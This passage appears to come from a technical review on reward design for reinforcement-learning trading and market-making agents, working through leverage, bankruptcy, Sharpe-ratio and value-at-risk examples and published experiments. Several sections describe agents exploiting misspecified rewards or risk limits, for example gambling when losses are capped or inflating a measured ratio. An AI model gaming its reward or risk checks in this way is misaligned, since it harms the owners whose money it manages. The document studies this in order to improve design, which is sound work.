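Bankruptcy also ends the agent's future profits, which can be enough to deter it. Suppose that at each step the agent can either make a safe trade that earns $1 or take the fair bet at leverage 20, with its expected recorded profit of $50. It pays out its profits, so it starts every step with $100 until it goes bankrupt. Let *V* be the expected total of later rewards if it survives. The gamble gains $49 over the safe trade but forfeits γ*V* half the time, so it is worth taking if

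49 > ½γ*V*, or γ*V* < 98.

Safe trading forever gives a γ*V* of $99 when γ is 0.99, which is just enough to deter the agent from gambling, but only $19 when γ is 0.95, and the agent gambles. Heavier discounting therefore encourages gambling because it reduces the value the agent places on the future earnings it would lose in bankruptcy.

Short episodes have the same effect. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the best plan is to trade safely until six steps remain and then gamble at each step. The agent survives all six gambles in only one of 64 episodes on average. Lengthening the episode adds safe trading at the start but doesn't change the gambling in the last six steps, provided the agent can observe how much time is left. The designer can remove this effect by adding an estimate of the value of continuing when time runs out.

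Resetting the account after bankruptcy can entirely remove the deterrent to excessive risk. If the simulator refills a bankrupt account and the training algorithm treats the refill as an ordinary next step, the agent loses no future rewards by going bankrupt, so it gambles every time.

### Costs the simulator leaves out

Leaving out costs has a similar effect to leaving out losses. Saidd writes that many studies of trading agents omit or undermodel the bid–ask spread, financing costs and margin liquidation, and that the resulting policies may be profitable only because the simulator is permissive.

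Financing costs can decide whether leverage is worthwhile at all. Suppose an asset returns 5% a year and the broker charges 6% on loans. At a leverage *L* of 1 or more, the account earns

5*L* − 6(*L* − 1) = 6 − *L* percent,

so an agent that maximises expected profit should not borrow. If the simulator omits the interest, the recorded return is 5*L* percent and the agent borrows as much as it can. At leverage 10 the simulator records a profit of 50%, while a real account would lose 4%.

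Price impact limits the position in a different way, because the cost per dollar rises with the size of the order. Suppose a signal predicts a gain of 0.1%, and an order raises the average price paid in proportion to its size, by 0.1% for a $1 million order. Expected profit peaks at an order of $500,000, which earns $250. An order of $5 million loses $20,000, but a simulator without price impact records a profit of $5,000 for it.

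These rewards are misspecified even for a risk-neutral owner, who still pays interest and whose trades move prices. Fixing them is simpler than choosing the right degree of risk aversion, because the designer only needs to measure the costs correctly.

A reward can be correct for every position the designer checks and still lead the agent to a disastrous one. Cross and colleagues prove more generally that in a world with finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. In their railway example, the agent's values match human values in three of four switch settings, but it assigns the highest value to the setting in which two trains crash. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. In trading, truncated losses and missing costs make one likely because they overstate the reward most for the largest positions.

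### The Sharpe ratio and position size

A designer who distrusts raw profit may reward the Sharpe ratio instead. As Peters noted, leverage does not change this ratio before costs. The Sharpe ratio discourages an agent from choosing a volatile asset with a poor return, but it gives no reason to hold less of the chosen asset. The position size then depends on factors such as the initial settings of the training algorithm or the position limit.

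Borrowing costs give the agent only a small incentive to reduce leverage. If an asset has an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, and the broker charges one percentage point above the risk-free rate, the Sharpe ratio, ignoring bankruptcy, is 0.25 at leverage 1, 0.205 at leverage 10 and 0.2005 at leverage 100. An agent that cut its leverage from 100 to 10 would raise its Sharpe ratio by less than 0.005.

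Once the agent has a record of returns, rewarding it on the Sharpe ratio can encourage it to increase leverage. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann et al., 2002) considers a fund manager partway through a measurement period. Suppose the period is 40% over, the average excess return so far is −2% with a volatility of 15%, and the manager has a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 for the rest. The paper's formula gives a ratio for the whole period of 0.29 if volatility stays at 15%, 0.40 if the manager triples the leverage and 0.43 if they raise it tenfold. The ratio rises because large later returns make the poor start count for less. After a good start, the best policy is to keep the expected return near its past average.

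A trading agent that observes its own record and is rewarded with the episode's Sharpe ratio faces the same incentive. Acting on it can considerably harm the agent's owner. According to *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings*, a manager who maximises the ratio over a short horizon significantly harms an investor whose horizon is only a little longer.

### Selling insurance against crashes

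The Sharpe ratio counts unusually large gains as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues simulated analysts who always knew which half of the companies in an industry would outperform the other half over the next year. Buying the winners and betting against the losers never lost money between 1981 and 1999. Yet a fund that divided its capital equally among these analysts had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because its gains varied from year to year.

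A manager can therefore raise the ratio by trading the largest gains for a steady income, and can earn more by insuring other investors against crashes. In one example, an index with an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 put options, which pay the buyer if the index falls more than 12%, and 0.77 call options, which pay the buyer if it rises more than 12%. This raises the ratio to 0.743 without requiring any skill, because the options trade at their theoretical prices.

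The improvement comes with much larger losses in a crash. If the index fell 30%, an investor with $100 in it would lose $30. The option seller, who needs only about $95 for the same holding after collecting the premiums, would lose about $72. In the model, such a fall happens about once in 2,000 years, but US shares fell more than 30% in 2008.

That increase is in the true Sharpe ratio, so more data would not correct it. A ratio measured on a short record can be even more misleading. Suppose an agent bets $1 on a fair coin and doubles its stake after each loss. A cycle ends when the agent wins or has lost seven times in a row. Each cycle earns $1 with probability 127/128 and otherwise loses $127, so the average profit and the true Sharpe ratio are both zero. But a record of 20 cycles has an 85% chance of containing no losing cycle. Every cycle in such a record earns $1, so the standard deviation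 is zero and the measured ratio is infinite. An agent can do something similar in a market without options by buying more whenever the price falls. Saidd's simulator includes an action for adding to a losing position.

Goetzmann and colleagues describe a case from a newspaper account. In 1998, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry. Its manager reportedly promised gains of 1–2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the relevant shares fell more than 30%. The fund had apparently sold insurance against a fall in US share indices, and the Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

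Judging performance over a longer period is only a partial remedy. A strategy with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that postponing human managers' bonuses, or taking them back after later losses, still leaves ways to game performance pay. Delaying an agent's reward until the end of the episode has the same weakness.

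*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll and Welch, 2007) reports that gaming can substantially distort popular performance measures even when trading costs are high. It also derives a measure that resists manipulation and resembles the average of a power utility function over the record of returns. Tom's √*w* is one such function. A measure of this kind would score the 20 winning cycles as 20 small gains instead of dividing by a standard deviation of zero, but it still couldn't account for a crash that isn't in the data.

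### How a value-at-risk limit can enlarge the worst losses

A designer might instead let the agent pursue profit subject to a value-at-risk limit, such as at most a 1% chance of losing more than $10. This restricts how often losses exceed $10, but not how large those losses are.

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) work out how a risk-averse investor responds to a Value-at-Risk limit. Suppose Dick, who maximises expected log wealth, has $100 and can buy claims on three possible outcomes. A claim that pays $1 in the good outcome costs 83.5 cents, one that pays $1 in the bad outcome costs 13.5 cents, and one that pays $1 in the worst outcome costs 3 cents.

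| Outcome | Chance | Wealth without a limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | $107.8 | $104.1 |
| Bad | 9% | $66.7 | $90.0 |
| Worst | 1% | $33.3 | $32.2 |

The limit forces Dick to insure himself against the bad outcome. He leaves the worst outcome uninsured because the limit permits it and because insuring against it costs three times the expected payout. He accepts slightly less wealth in the worst outcome to help pay for the insurance he needs, so his largest loss rises from $66.7 to $67.8.

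The effect is also modest in Basak and Shapiro's own calculations, where losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% larger with a value-at-risk limit than with no limit. They report that these losses are often two to ten times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under an alternative rule that limits the expected loss. If the market has fallen and it is uncertain whether their investor will finish above the required level, the investor bets more heavily on shares than an unconstrained one would, to get back above it.

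A risk limit can fail completely when an agent's losses are capped, even if the limit is on CVaR (also called expected shortfall), the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose the agent sells insurance that pays $1,000 with a probability of one in 1,000. The average payout over the worst 1% of cases is $100. Insurance that pays $1 million with a probability of one in a million gives the same average. In standard models, buyers pay more per dollar of expected payout when the disaster is less likely, so the agent can collect larger premiums without raising its CVaR by insuring against rarer disasters. If the agent has only $100 of capital, it will never pay more than $100 on either policy.

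Armstrong and Brigo use this kind of construction to prove that a CVaR limit does not change the highest utility such a trader can reach. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the failure to the way measured risk doubles when a position doubles. The trader can therefore enlarge a position without limit if it costs nothing, has no measured risk and might make a profit. The paper's worst case is a risk-neutral trader with limited liability, and an agent trained on profit with losses counted as zero fits the same description.

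These results concern limits on wealth at the end of the period. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, find that a limit can work if the risk manager applies it to the trader's current holdings throughout. If it is strict enough relative to the asset's Sharpe ratio, it acts as a position limit. With the 5% return and 20% volatility used earlier and no interest, a daily 1% value-at-risk limit of $5 on a $100 account restricts exposure to about $172. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* also finds that the harmful effects in earlier work disappear when the model treats the limit consistently over time. Basak and Shapiro partly disagree, reporting that their pattern persists when the constraint applies repeatedly, though they do not publish the details. The difference may come from how much freedom the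 trader has between checks.

A designer who penalises value at risk only at the end of an episode is therefore using the weaker limit. Even continuous checks may fail if the agent can trade derivatives. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse argue that a trader could satisfy the limit at every moment by repeatedly replacing one risky option with another. This matters for hedging agents, some of which have learned to speculate under a risk measure.

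### What a step-by-step reward can express

An ordinary reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a designer can make a risk-neutral reward risk-averse by changing the numbers it assigns at each step. Let *G*₁ be the discounted sum of the original rewards along one run. The designer wants a new reward whose sum is *G*₂ = *f*(*G*₁), where *f* flattens as profit grows, as the logarithm does. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the two sums rank all runs in the same order, then

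*G*₁ = *b G*₂ + *a*, with *b* > 0.

The new reward can rescale or shift the total reward, but it can't transform it nonlinearly. This rules out applying any of the standard risk-averse utility functions, including the logarithm, to total reward.

For example, suppose an agent trades for two steps, each earning either $0 or $100, and the designer values total profit at its square root. A $100 gain in the second step adds 10 to that value if the first step earned nothing, but only 4.1 if the first step earned $100. If the state contains no record of earlier profits, the reward for that gain must be the same in both cases.

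Adding wealth to the state solves this particular problem. For any utility function *U*, the designer can set the reward for moving from wealth *W* to *W*′ at

*U*(*W*′) − *U*(*W*).

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is the utility of final wealth minus the utility of starting wealth. The log-wealth reward is an example.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those in which wealth jumps for no reason. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other transformations may be possible when one considers only the sequences an environment can produce. They object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward might not work in another one. This objection barely applies here, because new wealth equals old wealth plus profit in every market.

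Including wealth in the state can also make a bad reward more dangerous. If losses stop once the balance reaches zero, an agent that observes its balance can learn to trade carefully when its account is full and bet the maximum when it is nearly empty.

Adding information to the state also doesn't help with value at risk measured across many runs. Under any ordinary reward, an agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies has an expected score halfway between theirs. Suppose one policy never loses and the other loses $100 with a probability of 1.5%. Their 1% values at risk are $0 and $100. The coin-tossing agent loses $100 with a probability of only 0.75%, so its value at risk is $0 instead of the halfway value of $50. Variance and CVaR don't average this way either, whatever information the state includes, so training on CVaR requires specialised methods.

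Written mandates are also hard to express as a reward. A designer may want to maximize one expected total while keeping another above a threshold. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward ranks all policies according to that goal. This is a demanding standard, because the reward must order every pair of policies correctly. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to rank first, there is always a reward that achieves this. But training often fails to reach the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

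Some aims concern what could happen to the agent as well as what does happen. An owner might require that the account always be able to survive a 20% price fall without liquidation. With a maintenance margin of 5%, leverage must stay below about 4.2, and a designer can penalise anything higher. If the broker then raises the margin to 10%, the safe maximum drops to about 3.6, but the old reward still doesn't penalise leverage between 3.6 and 4.2, which now breaks the owner's rule. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a requirement in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express a nontrivial requirement of this kind in all environments.

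## Experiments on simulated bets and portfolios

In theory, staking everything on the coin toss maximizes expected profit, while staking a quarter of wealth maximizes expected log wealth. A learning algorithm may find neither stake, because it learns only from the outcomes of the bets it makes.

### A standard algorithm plays the coin toss

Baumann and colleagues trained agents on the coin toss with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They used a public implementation with its default settings. The game again capped the stake *F* at 100% of wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran each trained policy 100 times, with each run starting from $100 and lasting 1,000 rounds.

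| Reward in each round | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $0.00025 | $115 |
| Change in log wealth | $5,645 | $15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | $17,517 | $956,884 |

The agent trained on profit finished with the lowest mean, even though its reward favours a high mean. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about $48,010, three times the log-wealth agent's mean over 100 runs. It rose because the larger test included luckier runs. A run that ends with $10 billion adds $10,000 to the average of a million runs. If only one run in a million does that well, a test of 100 runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. The agent had received some of these very high returns during training, so it assigned a high value to risky stakes.

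PPO still did not learn to stake everything. Staking everything (*F* = 1) would leave the median account with about 10⁻²¹ dollars after 1,000 rounds, and Baumann and colleagues note in their 2026 tutorial that PPO's policies were less harmful than this. A constant stake of roughly 0.69 (calculated from the published median, not given in the paper) would produce that median. But it would normally also give a mean of tens of billions of dollars over a million runs, far above the reported $48,010. The stake therefore probably varied, perhaps shrinking as the account grew, which would have prevented the largest fortunes.

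The same calculation for the log-wealth agent gives a stake of about 0.10, which matches both its median and its mean. The Kelly fraction of 0.25 would have produced a median near $50,000. PPO therefore bet less than the optimum under each reward, but changing the reward still turned a near-total loss into a 56-fold increase in the account. Baumann and colleagues say that the numbers vary between training runs and that agents with transformed rewards sometimes get stuck staking nothing.

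The last row of the table comes from a method that doesn't require the designer to know that the logarithm is the right choice. The program records one run at *F* = 1 and estimates *v*(*R*), the variance of the next change in wealth when wealth is *R*. It then builds the function

*h*(*R*) = ∫ d*R* / √*v*(*R*),

whose changes have roughly the same variance at every level of wealth. In the coin toss, gains and losses are proportional to wealth, so √*v*(*R*) is proportional to *R* and the integral is the logarithm. The learned version only approximates this. That it beat the exact logarithm probably reflects chance in training.

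Agents trained on a version of exponential utility, a different risk-averse reward, did worse and always learned to stake nothing. Exponential utility values wealth *R* at −e^(−*bR*), where *b* measures risk aversion. In theory, it favours a fixed stake of about 0.25/*b* dollars on the coin toss, however rich the agent is. The agents may have had too little to learn from, because with *b* = 1 and $100 in the account, the utility differs from zero only in the 44th decimal place. However, *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Time and State* (2026) reports that a policy learned with exponential utility closely tracked the known optimum in a simulated market with one risky asset.

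### Training on repeated rounds

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) report in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* that agents can learn to be cautious even when their reward is profit. Their agent starts with 10 units of wealth and chooses a fraction *f*, between 0 and 1, to invest. A win triples the invested money and a loss leaves a fifth of it. The agent invests the same fraction in every round of an episode, and its reward is the total gain at the end. They trained 20 agents for each setting, over 100,000 episodes, with episodes of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds.

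As in the coin toss, this reward favours investing everything for any episode length if the probability of winning, *p*, is above 0.286. The Kelly fraction is (2.8*p* − 0.8)/1.6, which is 37.5% when *p* is 0.5 and reaches the cap of 100% when *p* is about 0.857.

Agents trained on single rounds came close to the all-or-nothing rule. With longer episodes they moved towards the Kelly fraction, and they were already close to it with relatively few rounds. The tutorial by Baumann and colleagues also reports that this kind of training improved results on the original coin toss.

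It is surprising that this works, because the agents with long episodes score worse on their own reward than they could. Verbruggen and colleagues argue that when wealth compounds, an agent mostly experiences typical outcomes. If an agent invests everything in each of 20 rounds with even odds, its expected final wealth is about 121,000, but the median is 0.06. About 64% of that expected value comes from runs with at least 19 wins, which occur once in 50,000 episodes. An agent that invested everything throughout its training would experience about two such runs.

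Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. With five rounds and the same odds, 72% of the expected value comes from winning all five, which happens once in every 32 episodes. An agent investing everything would win all five more than 3,000 times in training, which should be enough to learn that the strategy is profitable.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests another possible cause. The agent chooses between a safe option that multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that doubles or halves it. An agent maximising expected wealth should switch to the safe option when the probability of halving exceeds 0.53, and one maximising growth should switch at 0.37. Agents trained on single decisions switched close to 0.53. Once they faced repeated decisions, the switching point moved quickly towards 0.37.

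These agents learned by minimising a "smooth L1" error, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Minimising squared errors gives an estimate of the mean, while minimising absolute errors gives an estimate of the median. The outcomes of a single round lie close together, so the agent learns something near their mean. After several rounds the outcomes lie far apart, and the estimate is likely to drift towards the median, which depends on the growth rate. Repeating the experiment with squared errors would test this conjecture.

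Either way, the improvement comes from imperfect optimisation of a misspecified reward. If agents bet cautiously because they rarely encounter the jackpots, training them for longer, or on thousands of simulators at once, may make them bet more. Rewarding log wealth avoids this problem, since better optimisation brings the agent closer to the Kelly fraction.

### Training on a geometric mean

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, change the objective and leave the reward itself alone. Their agent maximises

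(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × growth rate,

where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. To estimate the growth rate, the program adds up *N* successive rewards and takes the *N*th root of the total, keeping its sign.

After two rounds of the coin toss starting from $100, the four equally likely profits at *F* = 1 are $125, −$10, −$10 and −$64. Their square roots, with signs kept, are 11.2, −3.2, −3.2 and −8, which average to a score of −0.8. The score is 0 at *F* = 0 and 0.76 at *F* = 0.25. It is highest at about *F* = 0.32, a little above the Kelly fraction.

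Sheng and Baumann tested the method on two standard control tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, where it raised the median total reward for most values of λ. In the 2026 tutorial's test on the coin toss, the agent learned a winning policy with λ = 1. According to the tutorial, the method works only when the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, and the designer has to tune both λ and *N*.

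The root also causes a problem in trading because it shrinks large losses as well as large gains. With *N* = 2, a certain loss of $50 scores −7.1, while an even chance of losing $100 or nothing scores −5 on average. An agent that expects to lose would therefore prefer to gamble, much like the firm gambling for resurrection under limited liability.

### Agents at a hard position cap

The coin toss has no trading costs and no signal to follow. In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020) trained agents in an artificial market that has both. A signal predicts the next price change and decays by a tenth at each step. In one version, the reward is profit minus a cost of 4 per unit traded, and the position may not exceed 2 units, long or short. The market has no account balance, so the agent can't go bankrupt and its leverage is undefined.

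The best policy here is to hold the maximum position and reverse it only when the signal crosses a threshold. De Lataillade, who also co-authored this paper, derived that policy with colleagues in another paper. The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one network proposes a trade and another estimates its value.

Although the optimal policy is simple, the agents had trouble learning it. When an agent proposed a position above 2 units, the simulator cut it back to 2, which gave the algorithm poor information about how to adjust its proposals. Half of the 16 agents diverged, meaning their training never settled. Chaouki and colleagues then added a smooth penalty for proposals beyond the cap. The penalty is close to zero at 2 units, reaches 10 at 2.5 units and levels off at a value of 20. With the penalty, the average agent earned 95% of the best possible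 reward and the best agent earned 98%. Some agents still diverged when the rewards included random price noise.

The successful agents did trade to the limit, which is direct evidence that a profit reward pushes trained agents there even with trading costs.

The other two versions of the market have no cap, and the reward subtracts 0.3 times the square of the position. Agents generally learned to follow the signal and save on costs before they learned to control risk, so a designer who stops training early may get an agent that trades well but holds positions that are too large.

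Noisy rewards could also lead agents to take too much risk. In the version where trading costs rise with the square of the trade, the optimal policy earns a profit of 1.298 per step and a reward of 0.681 after the risk penalty. With noise ten times the size of the signal, the most profitable agent earned 1.674 per step, but no agent's reward was above 0.671. Since the risk penalty is the difference between profit and reward, that agent's penalty was at least 1.00, compared with 0.62 for the optimal policy. Its typical position must have been at least 27% larger than the optimal policy's. The reward counted risk correctly, and the excess risk came from poor learning.

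### How much experience a log-wealth agent needs

Lu (2023), in *Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Portfolio Optimisation*, rewarded agents with log wealth in a simulated market where they could borrow and sell short. The market's three assets had the same average returns, volatilities and correlations as US funds holding growth shares, value shares and gold had from 2018 to 2023. The optimal portfolio has a leverage of about 2.7 and grows at 11.4% a year. Lu tested PPO after different amounts of training, counting each step as one trading day.

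| Training steps | Equivalent in daily prices | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400 years | −13.3% |
| 500,000 | 2,000 years | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 4,000 years | 6.5% |
| 2 million | 8,000 years | 9.0% |
| 4 million | 16,000 years | 10.4% |

Real markets have only a few decades of price data. A designer can replay thirty years of data hundreds of times to reach two million steps, but the repeats add no new information about average returns. Lu's simulated market was also easier than a real one because its average returns and volatilities never changed.

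The agents with the right reward could also fail badly. PPO estimates an action's value partly from the rewards that follow it and partly from its own estimate of future rewards, and the designer sets the balance. When Lu set it to use its own estimate after a single step, the surviving accounts shrank at a rate of 38.8% a year and the tests averaged 1.3 bankruptcies. With a better balance, growth was 10% and no account went bankrupt.

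DDPG and two related algorithms never learned a good policy. In a simpler market with two stocks, DDPG's estimates of the value of its actions were still wrong after more than 10 million steps. DDPG succeeded when Lu replaced the actual returns in the reward with their expected values, which removed the noise. Chaouki and colleagues had more success with DDPG on noisy rewards, but their agents observed a signal that predicted the next price change.

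Lu's results make it harder to attribute excessive risk-taking to the reward function when an agent is trained on real prices. With so little data, an agent rewarded with log wealth may hold a position far from the growth-maximising one, and an agent rewarded with profit may take a position below its limit.

### Which agents could borrow

An agent's exposure can settle at exactly 100% even when no limit is imposed. *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025) tests a learning method on an investor whose utility, like that of Samuelson's Tom, is the square root of wealth. In one case the risky asset returns 7% with a volatility of 30%, cash earns 2% and loans cost 5%. If the rate were 2% for both cash and loans, the best leverage would be 1.11, so the investor should hold no cash. If it were 5% for both, the best leverage would be only 0.44, so the investor shouldn't borrow either. The optimum is therefore exactly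 1. In another case it is 1.5. The method's estimates of the investor's expected utility were close to the exact values in every case.

All the agents that could borrow in these experiments had risk-averse rewards, and those trained on profit faced a cap of either 100% of wealth or 2 units. So none of the experiments could have produced extreme leverage from a profit reward. Replacing log wealth with profit in Lu's simulator, while still allowing borrowing, could test this directly.

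The agent's behavior might depend on episode length. Suppose the coin toss allowed stakes of up to 2.5 times wealth. Betting the limit would give an expected profit of 12.5% a round, but the first tail would empty the account. In single-round episodes, half of these bets would win, so the agent would have plenty of evidence for the larger expected profit and would probably bet the limit. In 20-round episodes, betting the limit every round would avoid bankruptcy in only about one run in a million, and the agent might learn to bet cautiously because it never saw a profitable run at the limit.

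## Experiments on market making and hedging

Excessive risk-taking is easier to identify in market making and hedging, where the agent has a defined job, than in tasks where it depends on what the owner of the money wants. A market maker's job is to earn a margin by trading with other people, and a hedger's job is to offset a risk that its firm has already taken on. An agent that builds up a large bet on the direction of prices has failed at either job, even if the bet makes money.

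### The two parts of a market maker's profit

A market maker continually offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose the highest price any buyer offers is 100.00 and the lowest price any seller asks is 100.50, so the mid-price is 100.25. In an example from *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018), a market maker offers to buy 100 shares at 99.50 and sell 100 at 101.00. If other traders accept both offers, it earns 150. If they accept only the offer to buy, it is left with 100 shares. The shares it holds are its inventory, which is negative if it has sold more than it has bought.

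Spooner and Savani split the profit in each step into two parts:

profit = *S* + *I* × Δ*m*.

Here *S* is the spread earned, measured from the mid-price, *I* is the inventory and Δ*m* is the change in the mid-price. Buying 100 shares at 99.50 earns a spread of 75. If the mid-price then falls by 1, the inventory loses 100 in value and the market maker has a net loss of 25.

A reward equal to profit is the sum of the two parts, and the second part encourages speculation. If the agent can predict that the price will rise by 0.02, holding 100 shares adds 2 to its expected reward and holding 10,000 adds 200. Expected profit is linear in the position, as in the trading problem that de Lataillade and colleagues solved, so the best inventory is the largest allowed. If the agent can't predict prices, inventory of any size adds nothing to its expected reward, so it has no reason to get rid of what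 it holds. Selling at once would cost money, because the agent would have to accept a price below the mid-price.

### Damping the profit from inventory

Later papers on market-making rewards build on an experiment by Spooner and Savani, who reconstructed the order books (lists of outstanding offers to buy and sell) of ten European shares from eight months of 2010 records. Their agent chose among nine pairs of buying and selling prices, or cleared its inventory at the market price. It traded 1,000 shares per order and could hold at most 10,000, long or short. They trained it on about 120 days of data and tested it on 40 later days.

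They compared three rewards, two of which reduce the part of the profit that comes from inventory by a damping factor η:

- Plain profit: *S* + *I*Δ*m*
- Symmetric damping: *S* + *I*Δ*m* − η*I*Δ*m*
- Asymmetric damping: *S* + *I*Δ*m* − max(0, η*I*Δ*m*)

The asymmetric version reduces gains on inventory but counts losses in full. η was 0.6 in the main comparison. The last column of this table shows how likely a price rise must be for holding shares to increase the expected reward, if the price is about to move up or down by the same amount.

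| Reward | Inventory gains 100 | Inventory loses 100 | Break-even chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain profit | +100 | −100 | 50% |
| Symmetric damping | +40 | −40 | 50% |
| Asymmetric damping | +40 | −100 | 71% |

Symmetric damping reduces the weight of speculation relative to the spread, but when a price change is predictable, the largest inventory still earns the most reward. Asymmetric damping acts as a risk penalty, because an agent that can't predict the price loses reward on average for every share it holds.

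The results fit this reading. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of daily profit for five of the ten shares. Spooner and Savani divided profit by each share's average spread to make the shares comparable, and the unit is 10,000 spreads.

| Share | Plain profit | Symmetric damping | Asymmetric damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12 ± 155 | −12 ± 214 | 14 ± 11 |
| Vodafone | 7 ± 37 | 9 ± 93 | 10 ± 7 |
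| GSK | 13 ± 30 | 30 ± 136 | 10 ± 11 |
| Santander | 40 ± 256 | 27 ± 156 | 6 ± 13 |
| ING | −11 ± 343 | 90 ± 446 | −7 ± 69 |

Asymmetric damping made daily profit less variable on all ten shares, often by a factor of ten or more, while symmetric damping made it more variable on nine. The effect on average profit is much less clear. Asymmetric damping raised the average on only five shares, and 40 test days are too few to measure it well. For HSBC under plain profit, the standard error of the average is about 25, twice the size of the average.

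Spooner and Savani also varied the damping factor, η, on HSBC. Inventories began to shrink at an η of about 0.05, and at around 0.1 the agent switched from large, one-sided holdings to small ones near zero. Training also became more stable, with the variability of the total reward falling over time when η was 0.1 or more, whereas it grew without damping.

The final agent held an average of 104 HSBC shares, compared with 2,678 for a simple rule that always quoted at a fixed distance from the mid-price. The reward accounts for only part of that gap, because the final agent also received more information about the market.

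The plain-profit agents' problems probably come partly from poor learning. They lost money on average on three of the ten shares, so they did poorly even by their own reward. Spooner and Savani suggest that large swings in the value of the inventory obscure the steady income from the spread, which makes it hard for the algorithm to learn what its actions are worth. A reward that encourages large inventories would therefore also be harder to learn from.

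The experiment can't show extreme leverage. A market maker in this simulator has no starting capital, so its leverage is undefined, and the cap of 10,000 shares equals only ten orders.

### Penalties on inventory

If an agent rewarded only for profit speculates because prices are predictable, it should stop when they aren't. Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) could test this in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* because their simulator generated the mid-price from a formula. At each step, each of 20 investors placed a one-unit order with the market maker offering the best price.

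With no drift in the price, the agent trained on plain profit beat its simpler rivals mainly by earning more from the spread. It also learned to adjust its prices to attract trades that reduced its inventory. The reward gives no direct reason to do this without drift, but a smaller inventory did save on hedging costs. With an extreme upward drift, whose parameter was ten times that of the volatility, the agent began each run of 200 steps by building the largest inventory it could, as fast as it could. It could acquire inventory only by buying from investors, so their orders limited its purchases.

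Ganesh and colleagues then tried subtracting three different penalties from profit:

- 0.4 times the standard deviation of the inventory's profit over the last ten steps
- 0.07 times the square of the inventory's profit
- 0.3 times any loss on the inventory

All three made inventories smaller and less variable, though the paper shows this only in a chart. The researchers set the weights by trial and error because a very large penalty made the agent quote such poor prices that nobody traded with it, which removed the inventory risk but left the agent useless as a market maker.

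Other designs penalise the inventory itself. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts an amount proportional to the inventory's absolute size from the reward, and also forces the agent to sell or buy back anything beyond a limit. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (Guo, Lin and Huang, 2023) subtracts an amount proportional to the square of the inventory.

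These two penalties lead to different positions. Suppose the agent predicts a price rise of μ per share. With a proportional penalty γ|*I*|, a positive inventory adds

(μ − γ)*I*

to the expected reward. This is still a straight line. The best inventory is zero if μ is below γ and the maximum allowed if μ is above it. With a squared penalty ζ*I*², the expected reward is

μ*I* − ζ*I*²,

which is highest at *I* = μ/(2ζ). If μ is 0.02 and ζ is 0.00001, the best inventory is 1,000 shares, and if the predicted rise doubles, it becomes 2,000.

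Asymmetric damping behaves like the proportional penalty, because doubling the inventory doubles both the damped gains and the full losses. It raises the confidence an agent needs before it speculates, but once a signal is strong enough, the agent should still build inventory up to the position limit. A designer who uses either method therefore depends on that limit to control the largest bets.

Guo and colleagues combined damping, the squared penalty and a separate reward for the spread, and they capped inventory at 1,000 shares. Their agent made a profit on three stocks from the Shenzhen exchange while keeping its inventory low. They tested removing several of the agent's inputs but never removed a term from the reward, so it is unclear which term mattered. Episodes lasted only three to five minutes and the agent had to close its position at the end of each one, which may also have discouraged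 speculation.

### Where the results on damping disagree

Damping did badly in an experiment on Bitcoin. In *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making*, Sadighian (2020) trained agents on eight days of data and tested them on the following month. He compared seven rewards, each in 24 runs that varied the algorithm, the agent's inputs and the timing of its decisions. The agents could hold at most ten positions of equal size. The asymmetrically damped reward produced a profit in 2 of its 24 runs, compared with 7 for a similar reward without damping.

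Sadighian damps gains more heavily than Spooner and Savani do. The agent gets no reward for a rise in the value of an open position until it closes the position, but a fall reduces its reward by 35% of the loss immediately and by the full loss again at closing. Sadighian reports that the damped agents closed positions too early and missed large price moves, and that the results were very sensitive to the damping factor. Bitcoin also rose about 16% over the test month, so cautious agents gave up profit.

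Spooner and Savani's clearest finding was that damping reduced the variability of profit, whereas Sadighian compared total returns. But his results suggest that none of the seven rewards reliably kept inventories small. When Bitcoin fell more than 5% in under 200 seconds on 19 January 2020, every agent lost between 5% and 10%.

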